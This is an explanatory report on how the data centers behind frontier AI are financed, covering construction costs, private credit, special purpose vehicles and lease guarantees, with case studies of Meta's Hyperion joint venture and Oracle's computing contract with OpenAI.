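# How the computing behind frontier AI is financed, and what the risks are

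## What AI computing costs and who pays for it

Companies that train and run large AI models need data centers, which are buildings full of specialized chips that need a lot of electricity and cooling. A single large site costs tens of billions of dollars. OpenAI and Anthropic, which train some of the most capable models, cannot pay for many such sites themselves, so they mostly rent. Other companies build the sites, borrow much of the money, and repay it from the rent that OpenAI and Anthropic have promised for years ahead. The financing of AI computing refers to these loans, leases and guarantees together.

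The sums are now large enough to worry people outside finance. Economists and regulators ask what would happen to the lenders if tenants stopped paying rent. It is also unclear whether a company without access to such credit can still compete, and whether years of fixed payments make it harder for a developer to slow down for safety reasons.

### The parties

A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic (which trains the Claude models), OpenAI, Google or Meta. A *hyperscaler* is one of the few cloud companies that build data centers on the largest scale: Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle. Google and Meta are both frontier developers and hyperscalers. A *neocloud* is a younger company, such as CoreWeave, whose main business is renting out AI chips.

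Site developers find land, secure a grid connection and put up the building. Cleary Gottlieb's *Financing the Data Center Boom* (2026), a law firm's guide for investors, describes some that supply only a "powered shell", a building with electricity where the tenant installs its own machines. Several of these developers, including TeraWulf and Cipher Mining, began as cryptocurrency miners and already had a power supply. Chip makers, above all Nvidia, sell the processors. Banks, bond buyers, insurers and investment funds lend the money.

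The roles overlap in practice. Microsoft rents computing to its own customers and also rents some from IREN, a neocloud.

### The price of a gigawatt

Builders measure a data center's size by the electric power it can draw, because power limits how many chips it can run. A site that draws one gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 megawatts (MW), around the clock uses as much electricity as about 850,000 average American households.

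Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, an economist at Columbia Business School, estimates in *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026) that a 1 GW campus costs about $41 billion. This figure is the paper's estimate for a typical 200 MW campus multiplied by five.

| Part of the campus | 200 MW | 1 GW | Share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing equipment | $5.6 billion | $28 billion | 68% |
| Building | $2.2 billion | $11 billion | 27% |
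| Added power infrastructure | $0.4 billion | $2 billion | 5% |
| Total | $8.2 billion | $41 billion | 100% |

About five-sixths of the power reaches the computers, and the rest goes to cooling and other overheads. By Van Nieuwerburgh's figures, that is enough for about 5,850 racks of a current Nvidia system, with 72 chips in each rack, or roughly 420,000 chips. The computers cost more than twice as much as the building that houses them. They also lose their value years sooner, which matters to anyone who accepts them as collateral for a loan.

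Other estimates run from about half of this figure to well above it. Cleary Gottlieb puts the cost at $21 million to $31 million per megawatt, including chips and servers, or $21 billion to $31 billion per gigawatt. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in October 2026 that a gigawatt costs $50 billion. *Adding It Up*, from the financial newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), reports that Bank of America's estimate that month was $49 million per megawatt, and about $57 million for sites built mainly for AI. Some of the spread may come from differences in which megawatts are counted. Van Nieuwerburgh divides the cost by all the power the site draws. Dividing by only the power that reaches the computers raises the figure for the same campus from $41 million to $49 million per megawatt.

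Van Nieuwerburgh expects American builders to complete 183 GW by 2032. This and early work on later projects would cost about $10.3 trillion over 2025–2032, an average of 3.6 percent of U.S. economic output each year. For comparison, in an earlier draft from March, Van Nieuwerburgh put railroad investment between 1865 and 1890 at about 2.4 percent.

### Why cash no longer covers it

Hyperscalers long paid for much of their construction out of operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before it invests. Their capital spending, the money they spend on buildings and equipment, has caught up with that cash flow. By Van Nieuwerburgh's count, the capital spending of Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet totaled about $97 billion in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025. Projections for 2026 exceed $800 billion, which would surpass their combined operating cash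 flow for the first time.

The research group Epoch AI reached much the same result from the companies' quarterly filings. Between the second quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2026, capital spending by the five companies grew about 70 percent a year, while their operating cash flow grew about 23 percent. If those trends continued, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Starting the cash-flow trend earlier moves that date between the second and fourth quarters, and adjusting for seasonal patterns delays it by about three months. Oracle's spending had already overtaken its cash flow, Amazon's was about to, and Microsoft's would not until 2028. These projections extrapolate past trends and do not account for any extra cash the new data centers may bring in.

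A company can run out of spare cash while still making a profit. Epoch AI points out that all five companies are still profitable, and increasingly so. A company that buys $28 billion of machines pays at once, but if it spreads the cost over five years in its accounts, its reported profit falls by only $5.6 billion a year. The shortage is one of timing, and a company can cover it by drawing down savings, selling shares or borrowing. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports that Alphabet had already raised $85 billion by selling shares and that Amazon had sold bonds.

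Much of the outside money comes as *private credit*, which is lending by investment funds and insurers rather than by banks or through public bond markets. In 2025 projections reported by Van Nieuwerburgh, Morgan Stanley expected outsiders to supply more than half of the $2.9 trillion that hyperscalers' added computing would require over 2025–2028. It expected private credit to provide about $800 billion, some 70 percent of all the borrowing. Debt made up only about 40 percent of the $2.9 trillion, but the share is higher for buildings and power, where loans often cover 70 to 80 percent of the cost. Hyperscalers tend to let others borrow for these and buy the machines with their own money.

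Frontier developers without a hyperscaler's other businesses find it harder to finance their computing. Anthropic can pay its current computing bill out of sales. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) sets that expense, for the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.286 billion. But the bill is rising fast. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts it at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone, against $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of computing for 2026, Epoch AI reports. Neither company can easily put down $41 billion per gigawatt before the first chip is switched on. In March 2026 neither had a public credit rating, and Van Nieuwerburgh judged that they could not support borrowing on this scale alone. Renting from a hyperscaler in effect gives them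 the benefit of its standing with lenders.

### One dollar, from lender to chip and back

The borrower for a new data center campus is often a *special purpose vehicle* (SPV), a company created for one transaction, which owns the asset and owes the debt. If an SPV owns a single data center, that data center is the *collateral*, the property lenders may take and sell if the SPV does not repay, as a bank may sell a house when the owner stops paying the mortgage. The lenders usually cannot claim the other property of the company that set up the SPV.

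If the SPV pays for the whole campus, about 68 cents of each dollar it spends go to Nvidia and other equipment makers, 27 cents to the builders and 5 cents to the power connection. In many deals, the SPV owns only the building, and a hyperscaler or neocloud buys the chips with separate money.

Repayment begins once the machines are running. Customers pay a frontier developer to use its models. The developer uses that revenue, plus money from its investors if sales fall short, to pay rent to a hyperscaler or neocloud. That company pays the special-purpose vehicle (SPV), which pays the lender. On a five-year loan at 7 percent, repaid in equal yearly installments, the payments on each dollar borrowed are about 24 cents a year, or $1.22 in all.

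Because the financing depends on rent, lenders prefer a *take-or-pay contract*, in which the customer promises to pay for capacity whether or not it uses it. A developer that reserves $12 billion of computing a year and uses half of it still owes $12 billion. The developer's own customers seldom make such promises. Jeremy Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, contrasts Anthropic's obligation to pay for computing with its customers' freedom to leave at any time.

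The interest rate a lender charges depends on who has promised to pay the rent. Credit ratings rank borrowers by their risk of non-payment. Ratings that signal low risk are called *investment grade*. Those below are called *high yield*, and debt with these ratings is also known as junk bonds. IREN's $3.6 billion investment-grade program for its Microsoft contract costs a little over 7 percent a year, Cape Fear Advisors found, while the $2.4 billion it raised to serve customers without investment-grade ratings costs 9 percent. On a $41 billion campus financed entirely by five-year loans, a rate two percentage points higher would add about $540 million to each year's payments.

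A debt can also be split into *tranches*, each with its own interest rate and place in the order of repayment. An SPV might owe $25 billion at 6 percent, which it must repay first, and $5 billion at 10 percent to lenders who are repaid second and take the first losses.

If the tenant looks financially weak, lenders want a stronger company to back it. A *backstop* is that company's promise to cover set losses if the party that owes the payments stops paying. For example, a hyperscaler might agree to pay up to $3 billion of a neocloud's missed rent. A *residual value guarantee* is a promise to pay the difference if the asset is worth less than an agreed sum on a set date. If a company guarantees that a campus will be worth $10 billion in 2030 and it is then worth $7 billion, the company owes $3 billion.

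Company accounts show only part of these costs. An *off-balance-sheet obligation* is a promise to pay that companies do not record as debt under accounting rules, such as a five-year agreement to buy cloud services. A *lease not yet begun* is a signed lease on a building or machines that have not yet been delivered, and it does not yet count as a liability on the balance sheet. A company that signs a lease in 2026 for a building due in 2028 is bound from the day it signs, but the liability will not appear on its balance sheet until 2028.

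The supplier reports its side of the same promise as *backlog*, which is contracted revenue it has not yet earned and is listed in filings as "remaining performance obligations". A $60 billion contract spread evenly over five years adds $60 billion to the supplier's backlog on signing, and $48 billion is left after the first year. The supplier will earn the rest only if the customer can pay, which is why *circular financing* attracts suspicion. In circular financing, a supplier invests in, lends to or guarantees a customer that buys from it. For example, a chip maker might invest $1 billion in a neocloud that spends the money on the chip maker's products. The sale is real, but it is weaker evidence of demand than a sale to a customer spending its own money.

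### A training run and the capacity behind it

Training a model means running a single computation, over weeks or months, that sets the model's internal numbers. The contracts cover much more than this computation, though people often speak as if the cost of training a model were what the borrowing pays for.

Take an illustrative rent of $12 million per megawatt a year:

- One year of 1 GW: 1,000 × $12 million = $12 billion.
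- A 90-day training run on all of it: $12 billion × 90/365 ≈ $3 billion.
- A five-year commitment: 5 × $12 billion = $60 billion.

The run takes about 5 percent of the commitment. The tenant owes the other $57 billion whatever it does with the machines.

One reason not to rent for just 90 days is that shorter contracts charge higher rates. In the contracts that Cape Fear Advisors examined, commitments of five years or more cost $9.7 million to $18.7 million per megawatt a year, recent three-year commitments cost more than $20 million, and those of three to six months cost about $40 million. The comparison is rough because the deals involve different chips and customers, and most of the rates count only the power that reaches the computers. At $40 million per megawatt a year, the same 90 days would cost close to $10 billion.

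The other reason is that the builder has to repay its lenders. Rent of $12 million a megawatt each year brings in $60 billion over five years, and the campus costs $41 billion to build. If the builder borrowed all of that at 7 percent over five years, it would pay its lenders about $50 billion. That would leave $10 billion for electricity, staff and profit, plus a building with years of use left. A tenant who left after three years would have paid only $36 billion, less than the construction cost. No careful lender would accept that risk without a backstop or another likely tenant.

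### What the machines do the rest of the time

The 90-day run on a full gigawatt is also far bigger than the runs behind most current Claude models. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), stated in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. Outside estimates had typically been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, relayed a clarification that the count includes the later stages of training as well as the first. Vladimir Nesov replied there that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more, since the statement covers only "most" models.

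If each of the campus's 420,000 chips sustained 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly 40 percent of its rated speed, the whole site could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in under three days, for about $90 million of rent. In ninety days it could perform about 33 times as many operations. Real runs use fewer chips for longer, and some stages of training keep the chips less busy, so the true cost would be higher, but it would have to be many times higher to explain a commitment of $60 billion.

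Experiments explain part of the difference. Researchers try out methods, train small models to predict how large ones will behave, and abandon runs that go badly. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and development in 2025, about 60% of the total, and $2.7 billion on *inference*, the work of running finished models for users. The estimate rests on press reports of the company's year-end projections, so the exact shares are uncertain. At the rent worked out above, $4.1 billion would pay for more than 40 runs of 10²⁶ operations, and Anthropic released far fewer models than that in 2025. Computing cost more per operation then, so the money would have bought fewer runs, but final training runs were still probably less than half of the research and development spending.

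Two Chinese developers, which had to publish accounts to sell shares in January 2026, put an even larger share of their computing spending into research and development. The share was 79 percent at MiniMax in the first three quarters of 2025 and 95 percent at Z.ai in the first half of that year. Both had very little revenue and therefore few users to serve. The research share should fall as a developer's sales grow, although faster growth in research spending can offset this.

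More recent figures cover only the computing used for AI research and development, not a developer's total. In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers publish how they allocate computing, and gave Anthropic's own figures for the week of July 13–20. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), safety work took about 6 percent of Anthropic's research and development computing that week, and research carried out by AI systems themselves took about 12 percent. These shares may be different in other weeks, such as the one before a large training run.

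Frontier developers account for only part of what the hyperscalers build. Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI computing probably goes to other uses. The $800 billion in spending projected for 2026 also covers every kind of property and equipment the five companies buy, so it is a poor measure of what frontier models cost.

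## Meta's Hyperion data center: borrowing through a separate company

Although Meta can borrow cheaply in its own name, in October 2025 it arranged for a separate company to borrow about $27 billion for Hyperion, a data center campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana. Meta will be the only tenant. Van Nieuwerburgh describes this as the largest investment-grade corporate bond issue in U.S. history. Almost none of the debt appears on Meta's balance sheet, but Meta has promised to cover most of the losses if the campus is worth less than expected.

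### The October 2025 transaction

Meta started building Hyperion in December 2024 as the sole owner, according to *Data Centers*, a set of lecture slides (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026). In October 2025 it put the land and the unfinished buildings into a joint venture owned 80 percent by funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, a private credit firm, and 20 percent by Meta. The part of the campus that the deal covers will draw about 2.06 GW and should open in 2029.

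Meta (2025) announced that the Blue Owl funds had paid about $7 billion in cash into the venture, and that the venture had paid about $3 billion to Meta. The partners also agreed to split the development costs of about $27 billion in proportion to their stakes, which comes to about $21.6 billion for the Blue Owl funds and $5.4 billion for Meta.

Most of Blue Owl's share is borrowed through a special purpose vehicle called Beignet Investor, which issued $27.3 billion of bonds at 6.58 percent interest and will repay them gradually until 2049. S&P, the only agency to rate the bonds, gave them an A+, one notch below Meta's rating. Morgan Stanley arranged the sale. PIMCO, a large bond investor, bought nearly $18 billion, about two-thirds of the issue, and Fortune (2025) reported that BlackRock bought more than $3 billion.

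Van Nieuwerburgh and Fortune use the name Beignet for the joint venture itself, but Meta's announcement describes the debt as part of the capital that Blue Owl raised, which would put Beignet, the borrower, on Blue Owl's side of the venture. If so, Beignet borrowed more than Blue Owl's $21.6 billion share of the costs. Some of the extra money probably goes to interest, which comes to about $1.8 billion a year on the full debt and starts more than three years before Meta pays any rent.

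### Why some reports say $30 billion

The $27 billion figure can mean either the development cost or the size of the bond issue, which are almost equal. The $30 billion figure adds the owners' money to the bonds. Van Nieuwerburgh reports that Blue Owl paid $2.5 billion for its 80 percent, which values the owners' combined stake at $3.125 billion. Adding $27.3 billion of bonds gives $30.4 billion. Bloomberg Law's short notice *Meta, Blue Owl Confirm JV for Hyperion Data Center* (2025) used both figures.

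None of these sums includes the chips. The $27 billion pays for buildings and long-lived power, cooling and network infrastructure. That is about $13 billion per gigawatt, which matches Van Nieuwerburgh's general estimate for a building and its power supply. Van Nieuwerburgh also estimates that computing equipment costs $28 billion per gigawatt, so equipping the whole campus would cost Meta about $58 billion more.

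The site has also grown. *Debt markets evolve as data center boom builds*, an article by the law firm White & Case, describes a $30 billion deal for a 5 GW data center, but 5 GW is the size planned for the whole site. *Meta reaches $50 billion investment in 5-gigawatt Louisiana data center* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported in July 2026 that Meta had raised its budget for the site to $50 billion.

| Amount | What it counts | Date |
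|---|---|---|
| $27 billion | Development costs of the first 2.06 GW, without chips | October 2025 |
| $27.3 billion | Beignet's bonds | October 2025 |
| $30.4 billion | The bonds plus the owners' stake | October 2025 |
| $50 billion | Meta's budget for the enlarged 5 GW site | July 2026 |

### Short leases and long bonds

The lenders will not receive their last payment until 2049, and they want a tenant who is committed until then. Meta does not want to commit for that long because it cannot know what kind of building its computers will need in 20 years. Its leases therefore run for four years from 2029, with options to extend them to a total of 20 years. Van Nieuwerburgh notes that a generation of machines stays in use for about four years.

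The first leases commit Meta to paying about $12.3 billion, or $3.1 billion a year, which is far too little to repay the bonds. If Beignet repaid them in equal yearly installments over the 20 years from 2029, it would pay about $2.5 billion a year and still owe roughly $24 billion when the first leases end in 2033.

A residual value guarantee covers the gap. If Meta ends a lease or declines to renew it, the venture puts the property up for sale, and Meta covers any shortfall from the guaranteed value, up to a cap:

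**payment = min(cap, max(0, guaranteed value − market value))**

Under the inner part of the formula, Meta receives nothing if the property is worth more than the guaranteed value. The outer part caps what Meta can owe. Meta treats the full guaranteed value as its largest possible payment, owed only if the property were worth nothing. The guaranteed values for the whole campus total about $28 billion at first and decline over time, as the debt does.

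Suppose Meta leaves the whole campus in 2033, when the guaranteed value has fallen to an assumed $25 billion:

- **The campus sells for $30 billion.** The guaranteed value minus the sale value is −$5 billion, so Meta pays nothing. The sale covers the remaining $24 billion of debt, and the owners keep about $6 billion.
- **The campus sells for $10 billion.** The shortfall is $15 billion, and Meta pays all of it. Together with the sale, that gives $25 billion, enough to repay the lenders. Leaving has cost Meta more than the $12.3 billion it paid in rent.

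Meta can also give up some buildings and keep others, since each has its own lease and its own guaranteed value.

The guarantee lasts for the first 16 years of operations, four years less than the leases can run. It still protects the lenders whenever Meta can decline to renew, in 2033, 2037, 2041 and 2045. If Meta renews in 2045, it is committed to the last lease until 2049, when the bonds are due.

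Meta also takes on most of the risk before the campus opens. According to Van Nieuwerburgh's slides, it bears all cost overruns and delays. An investor's blog, findvalue23, in *Study*, describes slightly narrower terms, based on S&P's report. Meta covers overruns only beyond 105 percent of the budget, which on a $27 billion budget leaves the first $1.35 billion outside its commitment. It also pays full rent from June 1, 2029 even if the buildings are late, in return for credits that it gets back gradually. White & Case describes such terms as usual for these ventures. Hyperscalers often agree to pay the property taxes, insurance and maintenance as well.

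### Why the debt stays off Meta's balance sheet

Whether Meta must record the debt depends on who controls the venture, how certain Meta is to renew its leases, and how likely it is to pay out on the guarantee.

Under American accounting rules, a company has to include a special purpose vehicle's debts in its own accounts if it stands to gain or lose significantly from the vehicle and has power over the decisions that most affect the vehicle's economic performance. Meta plainly stands to lose, so whether it must include the debts depends on whether it has that power. Meta concluded that the most important decisions are those about finding new tenants and selling the properties, and that it does not control them.

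This reading is debatable. Meta manages the construction, will manage the property and will be the only tenant, and nobody needs to find new tenants unless it leaves. The argument for Meta's position is that the contracts already set the rent and leave little to decide while Meta stays, so the venture's results would vary mostly with what happens after it leaves.

Meta's auditor, EY, accepted the conclusion and approved the 2025 accounts without reservation. But it listed the question as a "critical audit matter", a label auditors must use for the hardest judgments in an audit, and said the question was "especially challenging" to assess. IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026), an opinion piece in a capital markets magazine, argues that investors should take this as a sign that the decision was borderline. A different auditor could reach the opposite conclusion about a similar deal.

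The rules on leases are less disputed. A tenant counts rent for optional renewal periods on its balance sheet only if it is sufficiently certain to renew, and Van Nieuwerburgh puts the threshold at a probability of about 70 percent. Meta does not treat its renewals as that certain, so only the first four years of rent count. Even that rent stays off the balance sheet until the leases begin in 2029.

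Meta would have to record a liability for the guarantee if it thought a payment was probable. It has judged that a payment is not probable, so it has recorded no liability.

Meta treats neither renewal nor a payment under the guarantee as likely enough to record. Van Nieuwerburgh calls the result a "probability vacuum" and argues in the slides that one of the two is certain to happen. This is slightly too strong, because Meta could also leave and the campus could sell for more than the guaranteed value. If the chance of renewal is 60 percent, and half of the remaining cases end in such a sale, the chance of a payment is only 20 percent, and Meta's two judgments are consistent.

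The example still supports the main complaint, because in 80 percent of cases Meta would owe either more rent or a payment under the guarantee, and its balance sheet would show neither in advance. A sale at a good price may also be less likely than in the example, because Meta would have most reason to leave if demand for AI computing had fallen, and other buyers would then pay less for the campus.

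The rating agency S&P leaves both the later leases and the guarantee out of its measure of Meta's debt, according to Van Nieuwerburgh. But Moody's, another agency, warned in February 2026 that hyperscalers' disclosures "may not show the full picture", and counted about $660 billion of lease commitments missing from the companies' balance sheets.

Meta discloses in the notes to its 2025 accounts that it could lose up to $45.95 billion on the venture, IFR reports. That figure combines Meta's existing stake, the money it still has to put in, the rent on the first leases and the full guarantee. Meta would lose that much only if it paid four years of rent and then left a campus that was worth nothing. Its balance sheet at the end of 2025 recorded the stake as a $1.8 billion asset.

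Hyperion is now a small part of what Meta has promised to pay. The Chinese financial site 金融界 reported in *Meta未来支出承诺增至约8250亿美元，大部分用于人工智能算力及基础设施* (2026) that Meta's commitments on leases that had not yet begun had reached $355.7 billion by the end of September 2026, almost twice the figure six months earlier. Hyperion's first leases make up about 3.5 percent of that total. Rijo (2026), in *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows*, reported that Meta had another $454.5 billion of non-cancelable purchase commitments, most of them tied to AI infrastructure. By comparison, the long-term debt on its balance sheet was about $81 billion.

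### A highly indebted vehicle and a lightly indebted tenant

Leverage is the share of a company's assets financed with debt. Beignet's is about 90 percent, or $27.3 billion of bonds out of $30.4 billion. Van Nieuwerburgh puts Meta's own leverage at the end of 2025 at 25 percent if its shareholders' stake is measured at accounting value, and 4 percent if it is measured at stock market value.

With leverage of 90 percent, the campus would be worth less than the debt if its value fell by more than 10 percent. Most borrowers with that much leverage would get a low credit rating, but Beignet's bonds earned an A+ because the lenders can also rely on Meta's rent and guarantee. The 90 percent figure therefore overstates the danger to lenders as long as Meta can pay. If Meta could not pay, the lenders would depend on the value of the campus, and the owners' stake would protect them only against a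 fall of up to 10 percent.

Borrowing the same amount directly would have raised Meta's outstanding bonds by nearly half, from about $59 billion to $86 billion. Meta could have carried the added debt, which would have been less than 2 percent of its $1.64 trillion stock market value in February 2026. It also kept borrowing in its own name, adding about $22 billion of long-term debt in the first nine months of 2026, so the venture supplemented its ordinary borrowing.

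### What Meta paid for the arrangement

Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that Beignet pays about 1.2 percentage points more than Meta would have paid on its own bonds. Over the life of the debt, this adds about $5.7 billion in interest, which Meta pays through higher rent.

Much of that premium may have come from how hard it was to sell such a large and unusual bond. Only large institutions could buy it, the main bond indexes leave it out, and Beignet does not have to file annual financial reports with the U.S. securities regulator. Soon after the sale, the bond's price rose by 10 percent, which lowered the yield for new buyers to 5.68 percent. If yields on Meta's own bonds did not change, the gap between the two yields shrank to about 0.3 percentage points. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that PIMCO made a profit of about $2 billion. Meta could have saved most of the extra interest if it had known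 how low a yield investors would accept.

In return, Meta can leave the data center every four years, for example if AI needs less computing than expected or new machines need a different kind of building. The guarantee limits what leaving will cost. A company that owns its data center has no such limit on its losses, but it keeps all the gain if the site becomes more valuable.

Beignet also borrows cheaply for a company with so little of its owners' money at stake. Its interest rate of 6.58 percent, fixed until 2049, is lower than the rate IREN pays even on the debt backed by its Microsoft contract.

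Van Nieuwerburgh thinks the largest benefit is to Meta's share price. Investors value Meta like a fast-growing software company, and they pay less for each dollar of profit at companies that own a lot of expensive infrastructure. Keeping Hyperion off the balance sheet helps Meta avoid that comparison. Even a small effect on the share price would justify the $5.7 billion cost, which is only about 0.35 percent of Meta's market value. But investors might not have marked Meta down even that much for the debt, since they can already read about its risks in Meta's accounts. IFR doubts the arrangement was worthwhile, because Meta seemed to have room to borrow and the deal drew scrutiny that ordinary bonds would have avoided.

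### Who would bear the losses

Van Nieuwerburgh argues in a September 2026 draft that such arrangements "transform rather than eliminate risk". Borrowing through Beignet changes who is exposed to uncertain demand for AI computing, but does not make that demand more certain. Those exposed now include pension funds, insurers and bond funds that invest on behalf of households. These investors may find it hard to see how much they depend on AI, or on the same few tenants.

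Several of the risks would also occur together. A hyperscaler that needs less computing may leave its rented buildings before the ones it owns. The venture would then have to sell a specialized 2 GW campus while other companies were also cutting back. Meta would owe the most under its guarantee when its own business might be weak. If it failed to pay, Beignet's lenders could not seize Meta's other property as collateral for the bonds.

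Van Nieuwerburgh also sets out the defense that these investors are well placed to take losses. Pension funds and bond funds borrow little, so they are less likely than a bank to go bankrupt if their bonds lose value. Data center vacancies were also at a record low in March 2026, and supporters of the buildout expected other companies to take any space that a tenant gave up. For Hyperion, though, the relevant demand is in 2033 or later.

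Meta has shed less risk in this deal than the general argument implies. It covers most construction overruns, pays the rent and makes up most of any fall in the campus's value if it leaves. Bondholders' main risk is that Meta cannot pay at some point before 2049, much as if they had bought Meta's own bonds. The deal has a larger effect on what outsiders can see. An investor who looks only at Meta's reported debt will miss an obligation that could reach tens of billions of dollars.

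Meta has reused Hyperion's ownership structure, although IFR predicted that the deal might not become a template because each new one would depend on an auditor accepting a close judgment call. In July 2026, Meta announced a venture with BlackRock for a campus in El Paso, Texas, with BlackRock holding 80 percent and Meta the rest (Meta, 2026). Verdict (2026) reported that Meta would contribute land and other assets worth about $2.3 billion and BlackRock about $4.9 billion. *BlackRock raises $12bn for Meta's El Paso data centre* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that BlackRock also led a $12 billion debt sale for the project. Having Meta as a tenant does not guarantee easy terms. The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets* reported that CleanSpark, a lower-rated company developing another Meta site, had to offer lenders large concessions in September 2026.

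## OpenAI and Oracle: a supplier borrows against one customer's promise

Oracle, a business software company that now also builds AI data centers, is borrowing to build for someone else, whereas Meta will use Hyperion itself. Oracle's largest customer is OpenAI, which reportedly agreed in September 2025 to buy $300 billion of computing over about five years. Oracle has to pay for much of the equipment before OpenAI pays it, and OpenAI still spends far more than it earns.

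### The contract and the Stargate sites

The Wall Street Journal first reported the deal, which Cyprus Mail (2025) described as one of the largest cloud contracts ever signed. The computing will come from Stargate, a group of data center sites that began with a campus in Abilene, Texas. OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank have said they will invest $500 billion in Stargate over four years, according to World Finance's *Is computing power ABS on the horizon to fund AI?*. The $500 billion is for construction, while the $300 billion is what OpenAI will pay for computing. The two overlap, so adding them would count some sites twice.

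The large payments probably begin in 2027. In *Oracle, Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors found a contract in Oracle's filings that will bring in more than $30 billion a year from fiscal 2028, which starts in June 2027. Oracle does not name the customer, but few companies other than OpenAI could sign such a contract. OpenAI's $300 billion commitment averages $60 billion a year over five years, so its payments would start below the average and rise as Oracle finishes more sites.

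### What Oracle has to buy first

$60 billion a year would rent about 5 GW at the illustrative price of $12 billion per gigawatt used earlier. That much capacity requires about $140 billion of computing equipment and $65 billion of buildings and power infrastructure, by Van Nieuwerburgh's cost estimates.

Site developers usually pay for the buildings, and they borrow against the long leases Oracle signs. If loans cover the usual 70 to 80 percent of the cost, the developers would need to borrow about $46 billion to $52 billion. Oracle has to fund the equipment unless a customer pays in advance or brings its own chips.

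A single gigawatt shows why the timing matters. Suppose Oracle pays the same rent per gigawatt for its building as Meta will pay at Hyperion, and 8 cents per kilowatt-hour for electricity:

- **Before opening:** Oracle spends $28 billion on equipment.
- **Each year:** OpenAI pays $12 billion. Oracle pays $1.5 billion for the building and $0.7 billion for electricity, and keeps $9.8 billion.
- **After two years:** Oracle has taken in $19.6 billion and is still $8.4 billion short of what it spent.
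- **After five years:** It has taken in $49 billion, or $21 billion more than the equipment cost.

If Oracle borrowed the $28 billion at 6.5 percent, it would finish repaying the loan in the fourth year, or later once the costs of staff and repairs are included. All the profit therefore comes near the end of the contract. If a customer left after two years, Oracle would have used chips, unpaid debt and a building on which it still owed rent.

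### Oracle's cash, debt and leases

Oracle's capital spending rose from $21.2 billion in fiscal 2025 to $55.7 billion in fiscal 2026, which ended on May 31, 2026. Its free cash flow, the cash from operations that remains after capital spending, is now negative.

| | Fiscal 2026 | June–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $67.4 billion | $19.3 billion |
| Cash from operations | $32.0 billion | $23 billion |
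| Capital spending | $55.7 billion | $28.5 billion |
| Free cash flow | −$23.7 billion | −$5.4 billion |
| Backlog at the end of the period | $638 billion | $664 billion |

To cover the shortfall and its other needs, Oracle raised $43 billion of debt and $5 billion from share sales in fiscal 2026. It planned to raise about $40 billion more in fiscal 2027, and said it did not expect to issue further debt in calendar 2026. By the end of August, it had already sold $20 billion of new shares (Oracle, 2026). Its borrowings were about $108 billion in November 2025, according to its quarterly filing.

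Oracle's free cash flow in the latest quarter was better than the −$9.56 billion analysts had expected, according to *Oracle tops estimates as AI demand tempers cash-burn fears* (Sophia and Nellis, 2026). Much of the improvement probably came from customers who paid early, since prepayments covered $11.36 billion of the quarter's capital spending. With the same spending and no prepayments, free cash flow would have been about −$16.8 billion. Prepayments spare Oracle from borrowing that money, but customers will not pay it again when Oracle delivers the computing.

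S&P expects a much larger deficit over the full year, nearly $42 billion for fiscal 2027, according to the bond trading platform BondbloX. It forecasts a shortfall of about $25 billion for fiscal 2028 and positive free cash flow by 2029. To reach the 2027 figure, Oracle would have to burn roughly another $37 billion in nine months. With planned capital spending of $90 billion to $95 billion for the year, it would do so if cash from operations fell back to $8 billion to $10 billion a quarter. That is close to the fiscal 2026 average, so one good quarter does not rule out S&P's forecast.

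Deficits are common among hyperscalers, but Oracle has unusually little financial room for one. S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) forecasts negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 at all six hyperscalers it covers. But Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft began the buildout with debts smaller than one year's earnings, according to the investment firm Algebris, quoted by Reuters. Algebris called their spending "aggressive but defensible" and said that Oracle's was not.

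Oracle has also signed about $260 billion of leases that begin between fiscal 2027 and 2029, and S&P counts them as part of Oracle's debt, according to PPC Land. In late 2025, when the total was $248 billion, World Finance reported that the leases ran for 15 to 19 years, while most of Oracle's customer contracts would end within about five.

If the rent on $260 billion of leases is spread evenly, Oracle will still owe $173 billion to $192 billion after the first five years. To cover that, it would need OpenAI to renew or other tenants to take over the space. Unlike Meta at Hyperion, Oracle has committed itself to leases that run longer than its customer's commitment.

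### Half the backlog from one customer

S&P estimates that OpenAI accounts for roughly half of the $638 billion backlog that Oracle reported in May 2026. The share was probably higher at first. Oracle reported a backlog of $455 billion for the end of August 2025, and if that already included the whole $300 billion contract, OpenAI made up about two-thirds of it. Later growth came partly from other customers, including Meta and Nvidia, which Oracle named in December 2025. That growth lowered OpenAI's share without reducing the amount that Oracle needs OpenAI to pay.

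Oracle expects to turn about half of its current backlog into revenue within three years. That means about $110 billion a year from these contracts alone, more than the $90 billion it forecasts for the whole company in fiscal 2027. Oracle can earn this only if the sites open on time and the customers can pay.

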